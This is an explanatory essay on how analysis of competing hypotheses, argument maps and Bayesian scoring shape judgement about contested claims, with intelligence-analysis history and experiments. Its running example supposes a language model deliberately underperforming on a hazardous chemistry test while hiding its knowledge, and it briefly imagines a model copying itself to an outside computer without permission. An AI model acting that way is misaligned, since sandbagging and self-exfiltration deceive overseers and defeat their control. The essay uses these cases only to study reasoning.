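# Do scoring rubrics for competing arguments improve judgement about contested AI risk claims?

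## What the scoring methods are and what counts as better judgement

In a structured method for weighing arguments, a person divides a disputed question into parts, rates each part by a fixed rule and combines the ratings into a verdict. Intelligence analysts use such methods to choose between rival explanations of what a foreign government is doing. Forecasters use them to put probabilities on future events, and people who study AI risk have begun to apply them to claims about what AI systems might do. Supporters expect the methods to improve judgement, while sceptics suspect that users mostly end up with the belief they started with, expressed as a number.

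In a hypothetical case, two well-informed researchers, Ruth and Tomas, disagree about whether a language model deliberately underperformed on a test of hazardous chemistry. They have the same three facts and the same scoring sheet, which rates each fact from −2 (strongly against the claim) to +2 (strongly for it). The first fact is that the model did much worse on this test than on a test of ordinary chemistry. Ruth gives this +2, but Tomas gives it 0 because a model that never learned the hazardous chemistry would do just as badly. The second is that the model's written reasoning contains no sign of holding back. Tomas gives this −2, but Ruth gives it 0 because a careful deceiver would leave no trace. The third is that a short round of further training sharply raised the model's test score. Ruth gives this +2 because she thinks the model must already have had the knowledge, but Tomas gives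 it 0 because the training may have supplied it. Both followed the sheet's rules, yet Ruth's total is +4 and Tomas's is −2.

Before using the sheet, Ruth expected models to deceive, and Tomas expected them to be muddled. A person's prior is the probability they give a claim before weighing the evidence in question. A scorer launders a prior by producing a score that mostly restates it while appearing to follow from the evidence. Different totals do not prove that anyone has done this, because someone who knows how much chemistry a short training run can teach ought to rate the third fact differently from someone who does not. The sheet has also helped to locate the disagreement. If Ruth and Tomas could find out whether the training material contained any chemistry, one of them might change sides. A question like this, whose answer would change someone's view of a larger dispute, is called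 a crux.

### Three families of method

Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) is a method in which the analyst rates every piece of evidence against every hypothesis in a matrix and prefers the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. It is one of the best-known structured analytic techniques, a term that covers any set procedure intelligence analysts follow to make their reasoning explicit. Ruth and Tomas scored a single claim. Under ACH they would have to list its rivals first, and one rival is that safety training has made the model evasive about dangerous subjects, with no aim of misleading anyone. Their matrix might look like this, with a plus where the evidence fits the hypothesis and a minus where it does not:

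| Evidence | Hiding its knowledge | Never learned it | Evasive from safety training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low score on hazardous chemistry | + | + | + |
| No sign of holding back in its written reasoning | − | + | + |
| Sharp rise after short further training | + | − | + |
| Number of minuses | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The low score fits all three hypotheses, so it doesn't help choose between them, although Ruth had counted it as strong support. The explanation with the fewest minuses is one that neither researcher had considered. But each mark is still somebody's judgement. Ruth would erase the minus in the first column, for the same reason as before, and "hiding" would then tie for the fewest minuses.

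Richards Heuer, a CIA officer, developed ACH after a similar dispute. Yuri Nosenko, a KGB officer, had defected to the United States, and the CIA was split for a decade over whether the KGB had sent him. James Bruce, a former CIA analyst, recalls in the CIA's *Richards J. Heuer Jr. (1927–2018)* that Heuer first found the long case against Nosenko persuasive but later thought the case for him was better. Heuer wondered how two opposite arguments could both look so well supported, and concluded that each side had picked the evidence that suited its case.

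His remedy appears in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a chapter of *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), which collects articles he wrote for internal CIA use between 1978 and 1986. In two of the procedure's eight steps, the analyst works across the rows of the matrix, one item of evidence at a time, and then looks down the columns. Evidence against a hypothesis counts for more than evidence for it, because almost any reasonable hypothesis fits a long list of facts. But Heuer wrote, "You, not the matrix, must make the decision," and he told analysts who disagreed with the result to go back and add whatever they had left out. That is sensible advice for someone keeping a record of his or her own thinking, but it makes the finished matrix a poor independent check on that thinking, since an analyst can keep adding rows until the count matches what he or she already believed.

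The method spread after the attacks of September 11, 2001 and the mistaken estimate of Iraq's weapons. In the sections of the *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004* on alternative analysis and analytic integrity, the U.S. Congress asked for "alternative analysis" as appropriate, and for an official to make sure that reports met the standards of proper tradecraft, the trade's word for analytic method. Scholars often write that the Act made structured techniques compulsory, but the only technique those sections name is "red-team analysis", the deliberate challenging of a conclusion from an opposing side, which they treat as the common name for alternative analysis. They do not mention ACH. Fingar (2024), who led the reform of analysis, recalls in *From Mandate to Results* that the mandate came with no blueprint, and describes most of the required tradecraft as a repackaging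 of older practice. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which the reform created, then set out the detail. Its *Analytic Standards* (2015) require analysts to identify and assess plausible alternative hypotheses, and every agency to run a programme that evaluates reports against the standards.

*Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a report by Artner, Girven and Bruce for the research organisation RAND, found that the agencies had made little effort to learn whether the techniques improved analysis. Defenders relied on face validity, meaning that a technique designed to counter a known mental error, such as looking only for confirming evidence, seemed bound to help. They also had success stories, such as Bruce's account of an analyst fresh from a course Heuer taught who used ACH to see through a Libyan deception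 about a fire at the Rabta chemical weapons plant. A single success doesn't show how often the technique fails. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* (Mandel and Tetlock, 2018) went further, arguing that the common sense of prestigious insiders had taken the place of systematic testing and that some recommended practices might be making analysis worse. The agencies' research arm, IARPA, later funded CREATE, a programme that built software to combine structured techniques with crowdsourcing.

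An argument map is a diagram of a conclusion with the reasons and objections that bear on it, and what bears on those in turn. Part of Ruth's case would look like this:

- Conclusion: the model is hiding what it knows.
  - Reason: its score rose sharply after a short round of further training.
    - Objection: the training may have taught it the chemistry.
      - Reply: the training material contained no chemistry.

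Without any scores, the reader can see that this reason depends on the reply, and that Ruth has not yet given any evidence for the reply. Diagramming arguments is much older than intelligence tradecraft. Historians usually trace it to Richard Whately's *Elements of Logic* of 1826, though Whately's diagram is strictly a template, with no argument filled in. Van Gelder (2009), who has developed mapping software, reports in *earliest argument map* that he had looked for an earlier case for years without finding one. In the early twentieth century the legal scholar John Henry Wigmore drew trees of trial evidence to help advocates analyse proof. Goodwin (2000) argues in *Wigmore's Chart* that he also offered a way to assess an argument's quality, by how strongly it meets objections. Philosophers began using similar diagrams in the 1950s, and Reed, Walton and Macagno trace the technique from logic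 and law into computing in *Argument diagramming in logic, law and artificial intelligence*.

Numerical scoring comes in two main forms. One is the rubric, a fixed list of criteria, each with a scale, for scoring an argument, a report or a hypothesis. Teachers mark essays with rubrics, and ODNI's evaluators use one built on the tradecraft standards. Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019) adapted that rubric for an experiment in *Better Together*, converting the ratings "poor", "fair", "good" and "excellent" to 0, 1, 2 and 3 points and adding them up. Ruth's written case might earn 3 for its description of sources and 1 for its treatment of alternatives.

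The other form attaches probabilities to premises. Ruth might say that there is a 70% chance that the model knows the chemistry, a 50% chance that, if so, it can tell when it is under test, and a 20% chance that, given both, it would choose to fail. Multiplying these gives a 7% chance that all three are true. Or she might state a likelihood ratio for one fact, which is how many times more probable that fact is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. If scores would jump after further training in 60% of cases where a model is hiding what it knows and in 20% of cases where it doesn't know the material, the ratio is 3. Heuer suggested that analysts could do something similar by putting into each cell the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis were true.

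The practice of stating such numbers and then checking them comes from forecasting research. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a score for probabilistic weather forecasts in 1950, and the psychologist Philip Tetlock later tested political experts and volunteers in a similar way. Tetlock's work produced the term superforecaster, for a forecaster chosen for an excellent record on short-range questions about world events. Official practice has partly adopted this approach, in that ODNI's standards define "likely" in an analyst's writing as a probability of 55 to 80%.

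### Four meanings of "better judgement"

Accuracy is closeness to a known answer. For events that either happen or do not, the usual measure is the Brier score, which is the squared gap between a probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), averaged over questions. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives 80% to something that happens scores 0.04, and one who gives 80% to something that does not happen scores 0.64. Saying 50% every time scores 0.25. In puzzles where the experimenter can calculate the correct probability, researchers often use mean absolute error, the average distance between the stated figures and the correct ones. Calibration is narrower than accuracy and measures how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a forecaster is well calibrated, about seven in ten of the events given 70% occur. A weather forecaster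 who announces the yearly average chance of rain every morning can be well calibrated without helping anyone decide whether to take an umbrella that day.

A person's probabilities are coherent if they follow the rules of probability, for instance that the probabilities of exclusive and exhaustive options sum to 100%. People often break that rule by giving the parts of an event more total probability than the event as a whole, which is called the unpacking effect. Someone may put the chance of a major AI-assisted cyberattack next year at 40%, but then give probabilities that add up to 70% for the first such attack coming from criminals (30%), a state (25%) or anyone else (15%).

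Inter-rater reliability is the degree to which different raters give the same item the same score. Researchers often report it as an intraclass correlation (ICC) between 0 and 1. Marcoci and colleagues follow the convention that an ICC below 0.40 is poor and one above 0.75 is excellent. The ICC for the average of several raters is always higher than the ICC for a single rater, because individual quirks partly cancel. A high ICC for a panel's average therefore doesn't show that one person using the same rubric is reliable.

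Resistance to prior belief is the extent to which a verdict follows the evidence rather than the scorer's starting view. It has no standard statistic. An experimenter can give raters two arguments with the same structure, one for a conclusion they like and one for a conclusion they dislike, and compare the marks. Ruth could test herself by asking how she would have marked the evidence if the further training had lowered the model's score. If she would have called that sabotage and also marked it +2, her mark does not depend on the result. A person with good grounds for doubting a claim should still doubt it after weak evidence, but the prior should enter the final probability once, explicitly, and stay out of the ratings of the evidence.

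A method can improve one of these while leaving another unchanged or making it worse. Suppose Ruth's laboratory adopts Tomas's marks as its official scoring guide. Everyone's total is now −2, so agreement is perfect, but if the model really was hiding its knowledge, the guide has made Ruth less accurate. Averaging can also improve accuracy without reducing disagreement. Suppose Ruth puts the claim at 80% and Tomas at 30%, and it turns out to be true. Their Brier scores are 0.04 and 0.49, an average of 0.265, while the midpoint of their two probabilities, 55%, scores about 0.20.

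Making incoherent probabilities coherent can guarantee a gain in accuracy, but the gain may be small. If Tomas gives the three explanations in the matrix 45, 40 and 30%, they sum to 115%. Subtracting five percentage points from each brings the total to 100% and lowers the sum of his squared errors by only 0.0075, whichever explanation is correct. Probabilities of 98, 1 and 1% are already coherent but may still be badly wrong.

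Official evaluation depends on such links. Marcoci and colleagues (2018), in *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, identify three assumptions behind the American standards: that evaluators can apply them consistently, that they capture the main elements of good reasoning, and that good reasoning leads to more accurate judgements. An ICC bears only on the first. Marcoci and colleagues point out that consistency does come first, because if raters cannot agree on whether a report meets the standards, nobody can find out whether meeting them makes a report more accurate.

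### Which measures fit which AI risk claims

AI risk claims differ in whether, and when, anyone will be able to mark them right or wrong.

| Measure | Resolves soon | Resolves late | Turns on concepts or values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Yes | Not in time to guide action | No, unless people first agree on a test |
| Coherence | Yes | Yes | Only where people state probabilities |
| Agreement between raters | Yes | Yes | Yes |
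| Resistance to prior belief | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A claim that resolves soon has a date and an agreed test. An example is "by the end of next year, an AI company will report that one of its models copied itself to an outside computer without permission". A forecaster can make dozens of such predictions and get a meaningful score, provided the wording leaves little room for argument about what counts.

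The claim "AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100" is definite enough to score, but the answer will come too late for anyone deciding what to do now. If a prediction of human extinction came true, nobody would be left to score it. Researchers can still check whether a person's probabilities are coherent, whether raters agree and whether their verdicts follow the evidence, but a group could do well on all three and still be wrong about what happens by 2100. In place of long-range accuracy, researchers usually use a person's record on short-range questions, which is some evidence of care and good sense. No one has been able to test whether that skill carries over from questions about next year to questions about 2100. This gap matters a great deal here because most experiments on scoring methods use questions with known answers. Cruxes with early dates help somewhat, since they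 let people check part of a long-range argument while it is still in dispute.

Other claims would stay open even if everyone had all the facts. Ruth and Tomas might agree about every experiment on their model and still differ over the word "deliberately", because Ruth applies it to any learned tendency to fail tests and Tomas reserves it for something like a plan. If they settled on a definition, their ratings would converge, but they would have learned nothing new about the model. A forecasting record also can't settle questions of value, such as whether it would be a catastrophe for people to lose control of their institutions to AI systems that treated them kindly.

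Many of the best-known claims mix all of these. "Misaligned AI will cause an existential catastrophe this century" contains near-term predictions about what companies will build, a long-range prediction about what follows, and disputed ideas of misalignment and catastrophe. When a scorer gives each part a probability and multiplies the probabilities together, a good forecasting record directly supports only the near-term probabilities.

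## How scoring rules turn evidence into a verdict

Once Ruth and Tomas have marked their facts, they need a rule for combining the marks. They can add them up, or count the minuses as ACH does. Probability theory has its own answer, Bayes' rule, named after the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes. It follows from the basic laws of probability, so it makes a good standard for judging other rules. In its simplest form:

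revised odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the probability of one hypothesis divided by the probability of its rival, so 80% against 20% is 4 to 1. Suppose Ruth puts the odds that the model is hiding its knowledge at 4 to 1, and Tomas puts them at 1 to 4. They agree that the jump in the model's score after further training is three times as probable if it is hiding knowledge as if it isn't, so each multiplies their odds by three. Ruth moves to 12 to 1, or 92%, and Tomas to 3 to 4, or 43%. They still disagree, but only because they started with different odds, and anyone can see how much the evidence changed each answer.

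Under this rule weak evidence adds up quickly. Zlotnick explained this to fellow CIA analysts in *A Theorem for Prediction* using two boxes of poker chips. One box holds 60% red chips and 40% blue, and the other holds 40% red and 60% blue. A gambler draws chips from one box without knowing which it is, putting each chip back before drawing the next. Drawing red is 1.5 times as probable if the box is the mostly red one (0.6 against 0.4), so each red multiplies the odds by 1.5 and each blue divides them by 1.5. After 12 reds and 8 blues the odds are 1.5⁴, about 5 to 1, that the box is mostly red. After 56 reds and 44 blues they are about 130 to 1, even though the proportion of reds has fallen. Students who played this game at the University of Michigan gave much more cautious odds.

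The strength of evidence depends on how much more likely it is under one hypothesis than under the other, not just on how well it fits one of them. Schweitzer's *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence* gives the example of a remark by Israel's finance minister that the economy was one of war and scarcity. An analyst might put the chance of such a remark at 99% if Israel were planning to attack Syria within 30 days, and at 80% if it were not. The ratio of these probabilities is only 1.24, so an analyst who began with a 10% probability that Israel was planning an attack should raise it to 12%.

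The rule does not supply the starting odds, and with little evidence they dominate the result. In 1967 a CIA team replayed the evidence from before the Cuban missile crisis, starting from odds of 10 to 1 against the Soviet Union sending strategic missiles to Cuba. The calculation reached 3 to 1 against by mid-September 1962 and even odds by the end of the first week of October. Had the team started at 100 to 1 against, the same evidence would have left it at 10 to 1 against. Zlotnick thought that in such cases an analyst might do best to report only how far the evidence had moved the odds, which here was tenfold. (The raters of 1967 knew how the story ended, so the exercise is poor evidence that the rule would have given warning at the time.)

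ACH has no entry for starting odds, so it will diverge from Bayes' rule when some hypotheses are much more probable than others at the outset, as Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) point out in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*. The two can also disagree when the starting odds are equal.

### Counting only the evidence against

Many versions of ACH rate evidence on a five-point scale, from −2 for highly inconsistent with a hypothesis to +2 for highly consistent with it, and then add up only the negative ratings. Suppose five items of evidence have the ratings below. Applying Bayes' rule requires converting each rating to a likelihood, the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true. Here the ratings +2, +1, 0, −1 and −2 stand for likelihoods of 0.8, 0.65, 0.5, 0.35 and 0.2. This conversion is only an illustration, since ACH doesn't specify what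 probability each rating represents.

| Item | Rating under A | Rating under B | Likelihoods (A, B) | Ratio, A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | 0 | 0.80, 0.50 | 1.60 |
| 2 | +2 | 0 | 0.80, 0.50 | 1.60 |
| 3 | +2 | +1 | 0.80, 0.65 | 1.23 |
| 4 | +2 | 0 | 0.80, 0.50 | 1.60 |
| 5 | −2 | −1 | 0.20, 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Result | −2 | −1 | | 2.88 |

ACH ranks B above A because B has one point against it and A has two. Bayes' rule multiplies the five ratios and favours A by about 2.9 to 1, or 74%. The results differ because the analyst judged the evidence in the first four rows more probable under A, which ACH does not count. Bayes' rule would also favour B if −2 stood for a likelihood below about 7%.

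The reasoning behind the count resembles that of the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that science advances by refuting theories. One black swan disproves the claim that all swans are white, which no number of white swans can prove. In *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, Heuer tells analysts to reject hypotheses and tentatively accept only those they cannot refute, though he concedes that intuitive judgement can't fully follow the scientific method.

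Popper's argument suits universal claims, but "The Soviet Union will soon ship missiles to Cuba" concerns one government at one time, and almost anything an analyst could observe would still be possible if it were true. In the CIA's replay, signs of friction between Havana and Moscow counted slightly against the missile hypothesis, with a ratio of 1 to 1.2. An analyst using ACH could fairly have given them a minus, even though the missiles did arrive. In Bayes' rule, a true refutation is a likelihood of zero, which makes the revised odds zero regardless of the other evidence. Schweitzer therefore advised replacing any zero with a very small number.

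Heuer's best argument for the count is that supporting evidence tends to fit every hypothesis, and this argument doesn't depend on Popper. He compares such evidence to a high temperature, which tells a doctor that a patient is ill but gives little help in identifying the illness. Under Bayes' rule, such evidence has a likelihood ratio of 1 and so no effect, but only if the scorer rates it at exactly 1. Suppose Ruth lists twenty facts that fit "hiding its knowledge" and the rival explanations equally well but, being slightly too enthusiastic, gives each a ratio of 1.1. Together they multiply the odds by 6.7. A rule that ignores pluses prevents this error, but it also ignores support that does favour one hypothesis over the others.

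In one special case, the hypothesis with the fewest points against it is also the most probable under Bayes' rule. The hypotheses must start out equally probable, and the items of evidence must be independent. Each item must also be equally probable under every hypothesis for which it has no minus, and each point of inconsistency must cut the likelihood by the same factor. The analyst's ratings in the table break the condition about items without a minus, because +2 and 0 mean different things.

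*ACH0* (Heuer, Good and colleagues, 2004) describes an early computer version of ACH that can make the count look like a probability. The program has two ways of scoring. One adds up inconsistencies. The other multiplies a hypothesis's score by 0.85 for each inconsistent item and by about 0.72 for each very inconsistent one, then rescales the scores to total 100%. For the table above, the second method would give B 54% and A 46%, still without counting the pluses. Heuer and colleagues warned that this method could not produce accurate probabilities, but defended its simplicity by arguing that analysts seldom have the information a full calculation needs. In practice, analysts may not rely on the count alone. Most of those trained in ACH in Dhami and colleagues' experiment also weighed supporting evidence.

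### How a prior enters the score

Bayes' rule gives the prior its own term in the sum, but a scorer can still let the same belief influence the other entries. Heuer comes close to encouraging this by telling analysts to list their own assumptions about another country's goals among the evidence. He includes these assumptions because they often drive the final judgement, even though they may create strong preconceptions. The forum post *Bayes’ Law is About Multiple Hypothesis Testing* tries a similar matrix of pluses and minuses and finds that the prior is easy to forget and has to be entered with the evidence. Listing an assumption makes it visible, but a reader who sees only the total can't tell how much that row contributed.

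Leaving a hypothesis out of the columns has the same effect as giving it a prior of zero. In the matrix for Ruth and Tomas's model, "hiding" and "never learned it" had one minus each, so the ACH0 program would give them 50% each if they were the only columns. Adding "evasive from safety training", which had no minuses, would give that hypothesis 37% and cut the other two to 31% each. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen made a related objection to inferring the best available explanation. As *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection* recounts, he argued that people may have no reason to think that any of the explanations they have come up with is true.

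A vague hypothesis can also contain its own prior. In *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, Zlotnick imagines a big power that threatens a small neighbour and then moves troops to the border. "No invasion" covers both heavy pressure short of war and no serious pressure at all. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the troops would move in 80% of cases where an invasion is coming, 70% of cases of heavy pressure and 5% of quiet ones. If the analyst thinks pressure and quiet are equally probable when there is no invasion, the troop movements favour invasion by 2.1 to 1. If he is 95% sure that "no invasion" means pressure, the ratio drops to 1.2. Earlier threats might justify his confidence, but the arithmetic would be the same if he simply preferred that reading.

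The choice of rows can bias the result even when every rating is fair. If ten of twenty independent facts each favour a claim by 1.5 to 1 and the other ten each oppose it by the same ratio, scoring all twenty leaves the odds unchanged. But a scorer who remembers only eight of the favourable facts and four of the opposing ones will multiply the odds by 1.5⁴, or about 5.

Small biases in the ratings distort the verdict more, because they multiply. Suppose a scorer overstates the ratio in each row by a factor of 1.3, the difference between a rating of 0 and +1 in the conversion above. Few reviewers would object to any single rating, but over ten rows the error grows to 1.3¹⁰, or nearly 14, and evidence that should leave the odds even yields a probability of 93%. If another scorer understates every row by the same factor and reaches 7%, their odds differ by a factor of about 190 on the same ten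 facts. Random errors of the same size would partly cancel, typically leaving a factor of about 2.3. A scorer's prior is more dangerous than carelessness because it biases every row in the same direction, so adding rows makes the verdict worse.

Zlotnick hoped that Bayes' rule would guard against this by having analysts judge only the evidence, without having to defend an earlier position on the hypotheses. Schweitzer had mixed experience with the rule in the CIA's Office of Political Research, where his colleagues used it on live questions, including the danger of war between Israel and its neighbours. In the early studies, which named each analyst beside his or her trend line, some analysts chose probabilities to reach a result they had already settled on, though Schweitzer says this was rare. His office removed the names from those charts and added a separate chart where analysts could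 record their hunches under their own names. He says this almost entirely solved the problem. These changes address deliberate manipulation, but they would not reveal a scorer who sincerely saw each item in a slightly favourable light.

The prior can also affect the result through the weights if the scorer sets them after seeing the totals. In ACH0 an inconsistent item counts for 0.5, 1 or 2 points, depending on whether the analyst gives the evidence low, medium or high weight. Ruth could call the model's clean written reasoning weak evidence, since such reasoning may not show everything, and call the jump after training strong evidence. "Hiding" would then have 0.5 points against it and "never learned it" would have 2. Tomas could choose the opposite weights and get the opposite result. Either choice might be reasonable if they had made it before seeing the totals. Heuer's procedure does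 little to prevent this, because he treats the count of minuses as a rough ranking and has analysts reconsider each item's weight after seeing it.

Zlotnick's version of Bayes' rule makes a similar adjustment by raising the likelihood ratio to the power of a reliability rating between 0 and 1. A ratio of 9 stays at 9 when the source is wholly reliable, falls to 3 at a rating of 0.5, and becomes 1 at a rating of 0, where it has no effect. He warned that if the analyst's view of the hypotheses influences the rating, the analysis ends up in a "circular rut" that mathematics can't fix.

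Finally, a scorer can count the same evidence more than once. If one source supports a claim with a ratio of 3 and two other documents repeat it, the combined ratio is still 3. If the scorer enters all three as separate rows, the combined ratio becomes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, and someone who began at even odds reaches 96% instead of the correct 75%. To apply Bayes' rule correctly, the scorer should ask how much more probable the second document is if the claim is true than if it is false, given that the first has already appeared. If the second would have repeated the first either way, its ratio is 1. Often the overlap is only partial, as when two researchers test different models with the same flawed method, and the right ratio lies between 1 and what the second document would get on its own.

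ACH has the same weakness. If Tomas enters three transcripts of the model's reasoning as separate rows, "hiding" gets three minuses instead of one. Heuer and colleagues warned users of ACH0 that dependent items could make its guidance misleading. In the Cuban exercise, Zlotnick's team treated several reports of one event as one item and combined successive photographs of the same missile site. Schweitzer asked analysts to rate only one of any two items they saw as overlapping. These rules are sensible, but someone still has to decide which items overlap. A partisan who merges three opposing rows into one but keeps three supporting rows separate gets 27 × 1/3 = 9, whereas merging both sets would give 3 × 1/3 = 1.

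### When belief should affect the reading of evidence

A good scorer still takes prior beliefs into account. Suppose Tomas thinks there is a 1% chance that a certain model has copied itself to an outside computer, and an engineer reports that it has. Engineers of this kind report a copy in 90% of cases where there was one and in 10% of cases where there was not. The report is therefore nine times as likely if the model copied itself as if it did not, which raises the odds from 1:99 to 9:99, or a probability of about 8%. Because his prior was so low, Tomas is right to think the report is probably false.

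Tomas goes wrong if he then uses that 8% as the report's reliability and recalculates. In Zlotnick's formula, the ratio of 9 would shrink to about 1.2, leaving the claim's probability at 1.2%. This counts the prior twice, once as the starting odds and once as a discount on the evidence. The error grows as more reports arrive. After reports from three independent engineers, the correct probability is 88%, but Tomas would reach only 1.7% if he discounted each one this way.

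Zlotnick saw the same danger in judging Cuban refugees' reports of missiles near Havana. An analyst might doubt the reports because he doubted that Moscow would do anything so foolish, but that doubt already belonged in his starting odds. A legitimate reason for caution was that before 1962, agents and refugees had made more than 200 reports of missiles in Cuba, and aerial photography had confirmed none of them. If such reports are about as likely with or without missiles, their likelihood ratio is close to 1. Zlotnick suggested asking how much more probable unconfirmed reports of this sort would be if missiles were on their way, rather than whether a particular refugee was telling the truth.

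A belief about what the world would look like if the claim were true belongs in the likelihoods, while a belief that the claim is true belongs in the prior. Ruth's view that a careful deceiver would leave no trace in its written reasoning belongs in the likelihoods, and Tomas could accept it while still thinking deception unlikely. People can honestly disagree about such background beliefs, and *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* argues that even ideally rational agents can move further apart as they learn the same evidence.

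Philosophers also distinguish dismissing unwelcome evidence from examining it closely. In *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*, Kelly describes a dogmatist who believes that capital punishment deters murder, infers that any evidence to the contrary must be misleading, and ignores it. If two equally reliable authorities contradict each other, the dogmatist sides with whichever he consulted first. Bayes' rule avoids this fault because likelihood ratios of 3 and 1/3 cancel in either order. A scorer can test for this order effect by asking whether an item's rating would have been different if the item had arrived before the others.

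Kelly regards it as practically rational to examine contrary evidence more closely while accepting evidence that confirms one's view, according to *Virtuous and Vicious Selective Scrutiny* (2021). He notes that people are better at finding fallacies in arguments whose conclusions they reject, and the flaws they find may be real. But a scoring sheet can turn even accurate criticism into a biased total. Suppose there are four studies for a claim and four against, each with a likelihood ratio of 2 in its own direction, and two on each side are fatally flawed. Someone who checks all eight discards four and leaves the odds unchanged. Someone who checks only the four against discards two and multiplies the odds in favour of the claim by 4. To avoid this bias, a scorer must either check both sides equally or mark down the studies that nobody has checked.

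Even a careful scorer will sometimes find it hard to keep the prior out. President Kennedy was more likely to warn publicly about missiles in Cuba if missiles were coming, so his warnings seem to support the missile hypothesis. But he presumably hoped they would make the shipment less likely. Zlotnick found that analysts faced with this kind of evidence tended to judge the hypothesis directly. He suggested that they imagine even odds before the warning and ask what the odds would be after it. Because the imagined prior is 1 to 1, the answer is the likelihood ratio.

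In *Improving Intelligence Analysis*, the closing chapter of his book, Heuer tells analysts to ask whether different assumptions would lead to a different reading of the evidence. That question could help Ruth and Tomas with a disputed rating, though they would still have to use their own judgement to answer it. Zlotnick recommended repeating the whole calculation several times with different ratios and reliability ratings. If Ruth's verdict changes when she divides each of ten ratios by 1.3, it depends on finer distinctions than she can probably make.

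## Experiments on the analysis of competing hypotheses

Even if ACH violates Bayes' rule, it could still help people who would do worse without it. Researchers have tested this by comparing people who use ACH with people who work on the same problem in their own way. Some experiments measure accuracy, while others measure coherence, the influence of earlier beliefs or the quality of written reasoning.

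The method has eight steps:

1. List the possible hypotheses.
2. List the evidence that bears on them.
3. Draw the matrix and rate each item of evidence against each hypothesis.
4. Remove evidence that does not help to tell the hypotheses apart.
5. Add up the ratings against each hypothesis and draw a tentative conclusion.
6. Check whether the conclusion would change if a few important items meant something else.
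7. Report the conclusion.
8. Name future observations that would support or undermine it.

### The USS Iowa and other early tests

Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004), in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, asked 24 employees of a research company to judge what caused the explosion in a gun turret of the battleship USS Iowa in April 1989. The three possible explanations were that a crewman rammed the bags of powder in too hard, that static electricity set them off, and that the gun captain planted a device to kill himself and others. Participants received 60 items of evidence in four batches of 15, and after each batch they divided 100 points among the explanations. Half took an ACH tutorial and filled in a matrix as they read, rating each item from −2 to +2 against each explanation. The other half only read the evidence, then rated it at the end.

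Nobody has established what caused the explosion, so the experiment could not measure accuracy. It could measure whether people's existing beliefs affected how they rated new evidence, and they did. The more points someone had given an explanation, the more strongly they tended to rate the next batch of evidence in its favour, with a combined correlation of 0.31. People rarely mistook opposing evidence for support or the reverse, doing so in only 14 of 984 ratings. More often they gave +2 to evidence for the explanation they preferred and +1 or 0 to similar evidence for another. This is the kind of small bias that grows when a scorer combines many rows. (Some of the correlation may be innocent, since a person who knows about naval guns could have good reasons both for an early belief and for a later rating.)

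The correlation was 0.28 with ACH and 0.36 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the results differed when Cheikes and colleagues separated the 12 participants who had worked as intelligence analysts from the 12 who had not. Among the non-analysts, the correlation was 0.19 with ACH and 0.77 without it. Among the analysts, it was 0.30 with ACH and 0.18 without it, which was not a reliable difference. So ACH seemed to help the non-analysts but not the analysts, who were its intended users and were less biased to begin with.

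The result for novices is weaker than it looks because it compares seven people with five, and the statistical test counted each person nine times. ACH users also rated each item as it arrived, while the others waited until the end. Cheikes and colleagues found no sign that the delay mattered among the analysts, but they could not run the same check on the novices, the group that showed the benefit.

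ACH did not reliably make people less attached to their first impressions either. The researchers had chosen the evidence so that the early batches favoured ramming and sabotage, but by the end there was least evidence against static electricity. After all 60 items, both groups still gave ramming the most points on average. This may have been consistent with the participants' own assessment of the evidence, since they often disagreed with the researchers about how strong it was.

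Other early studies were also small, and some lacked a useful comparison. Cheikes and colleagues cite a 1999 experiment by Folker in which ACH helped intelligence analysts solve one problem but not another. *Evaluation of a Computer Support Tool for Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* (Pirolli, Good and colleagues, 2004) compared ACH with and without software, which tests the software but not the method. Dhami and colleagues describe a study by Convertino and colleagues (2008) in which nine groups of three students all used ACH. The students still showed confirmation bias, especially in groups whose members began with similar beliefs, but the study had no group without ACH for comparison. Kretz and colleagues had 27 junior engineers use either ACH or one of two other techniques. Those using ACH did not consistently think of more hypotheses or choose better-supported ones.

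These studies had mixed results, and most were too small to detect a moderate benefit or harm. They therefore do not justify the conclusion of a 2017 review by Coulthart that ACH was effective and had "a highly credible evidence base".

### Fifty analysts and four tribes

In the most informative trial, Dhami and colleagues randomly divided 50 analysts at a UK intelligence organisation into two groups. The analysts had an average of 14 months' experience. One group took a half-day course in ACH and then applied the method's eight steps to a written problem. The other group solved the problem however they liked and took the course afterwards.

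The analysts had to work out which of four tribes a captive belonged to. In the invented region of Zuma, 5% of people were Acanda, 20% Bango, 30% Conda and 45% Dengo. The analysts learned 12 facts about the captive, such as that he was under 40 and used social media, and what percentage of each tribe shared each trait. In the story, he had taken a truth serum, so there was no doubt about his honesty. If the traits are independent, Bayes' rule gives a 46% chance that he was Conda, 31% Dengo, 15% Bango and 8% Acanda.

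This answer depends on both the traits and the population shares. The traits favour Conda over Dengo by about 2.2 to 1, which outweighs Dengo's larger population. Acanda would be about level with Conda on the traits alone, and comes last only because so few people in Zuma are Acanda.

| Measure | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error of the four probabilities | 0.26 | 0.21 |
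| Sum of the four probabilities | 177% | 154% |
| Chose the right tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Used the population shares | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Took account of all 12 facts | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Checked whether a change of assumptions would alter the answer | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Correlation between rated and actual usefulness of the facts | 0.68 | 0.17 |

The difference in error was not statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.02 in favour of ACH to 0.11 against it. The trial therefore made a large benefit from ACH on this problem unlikely, but it did not show that ACH made the analysts less accurate.

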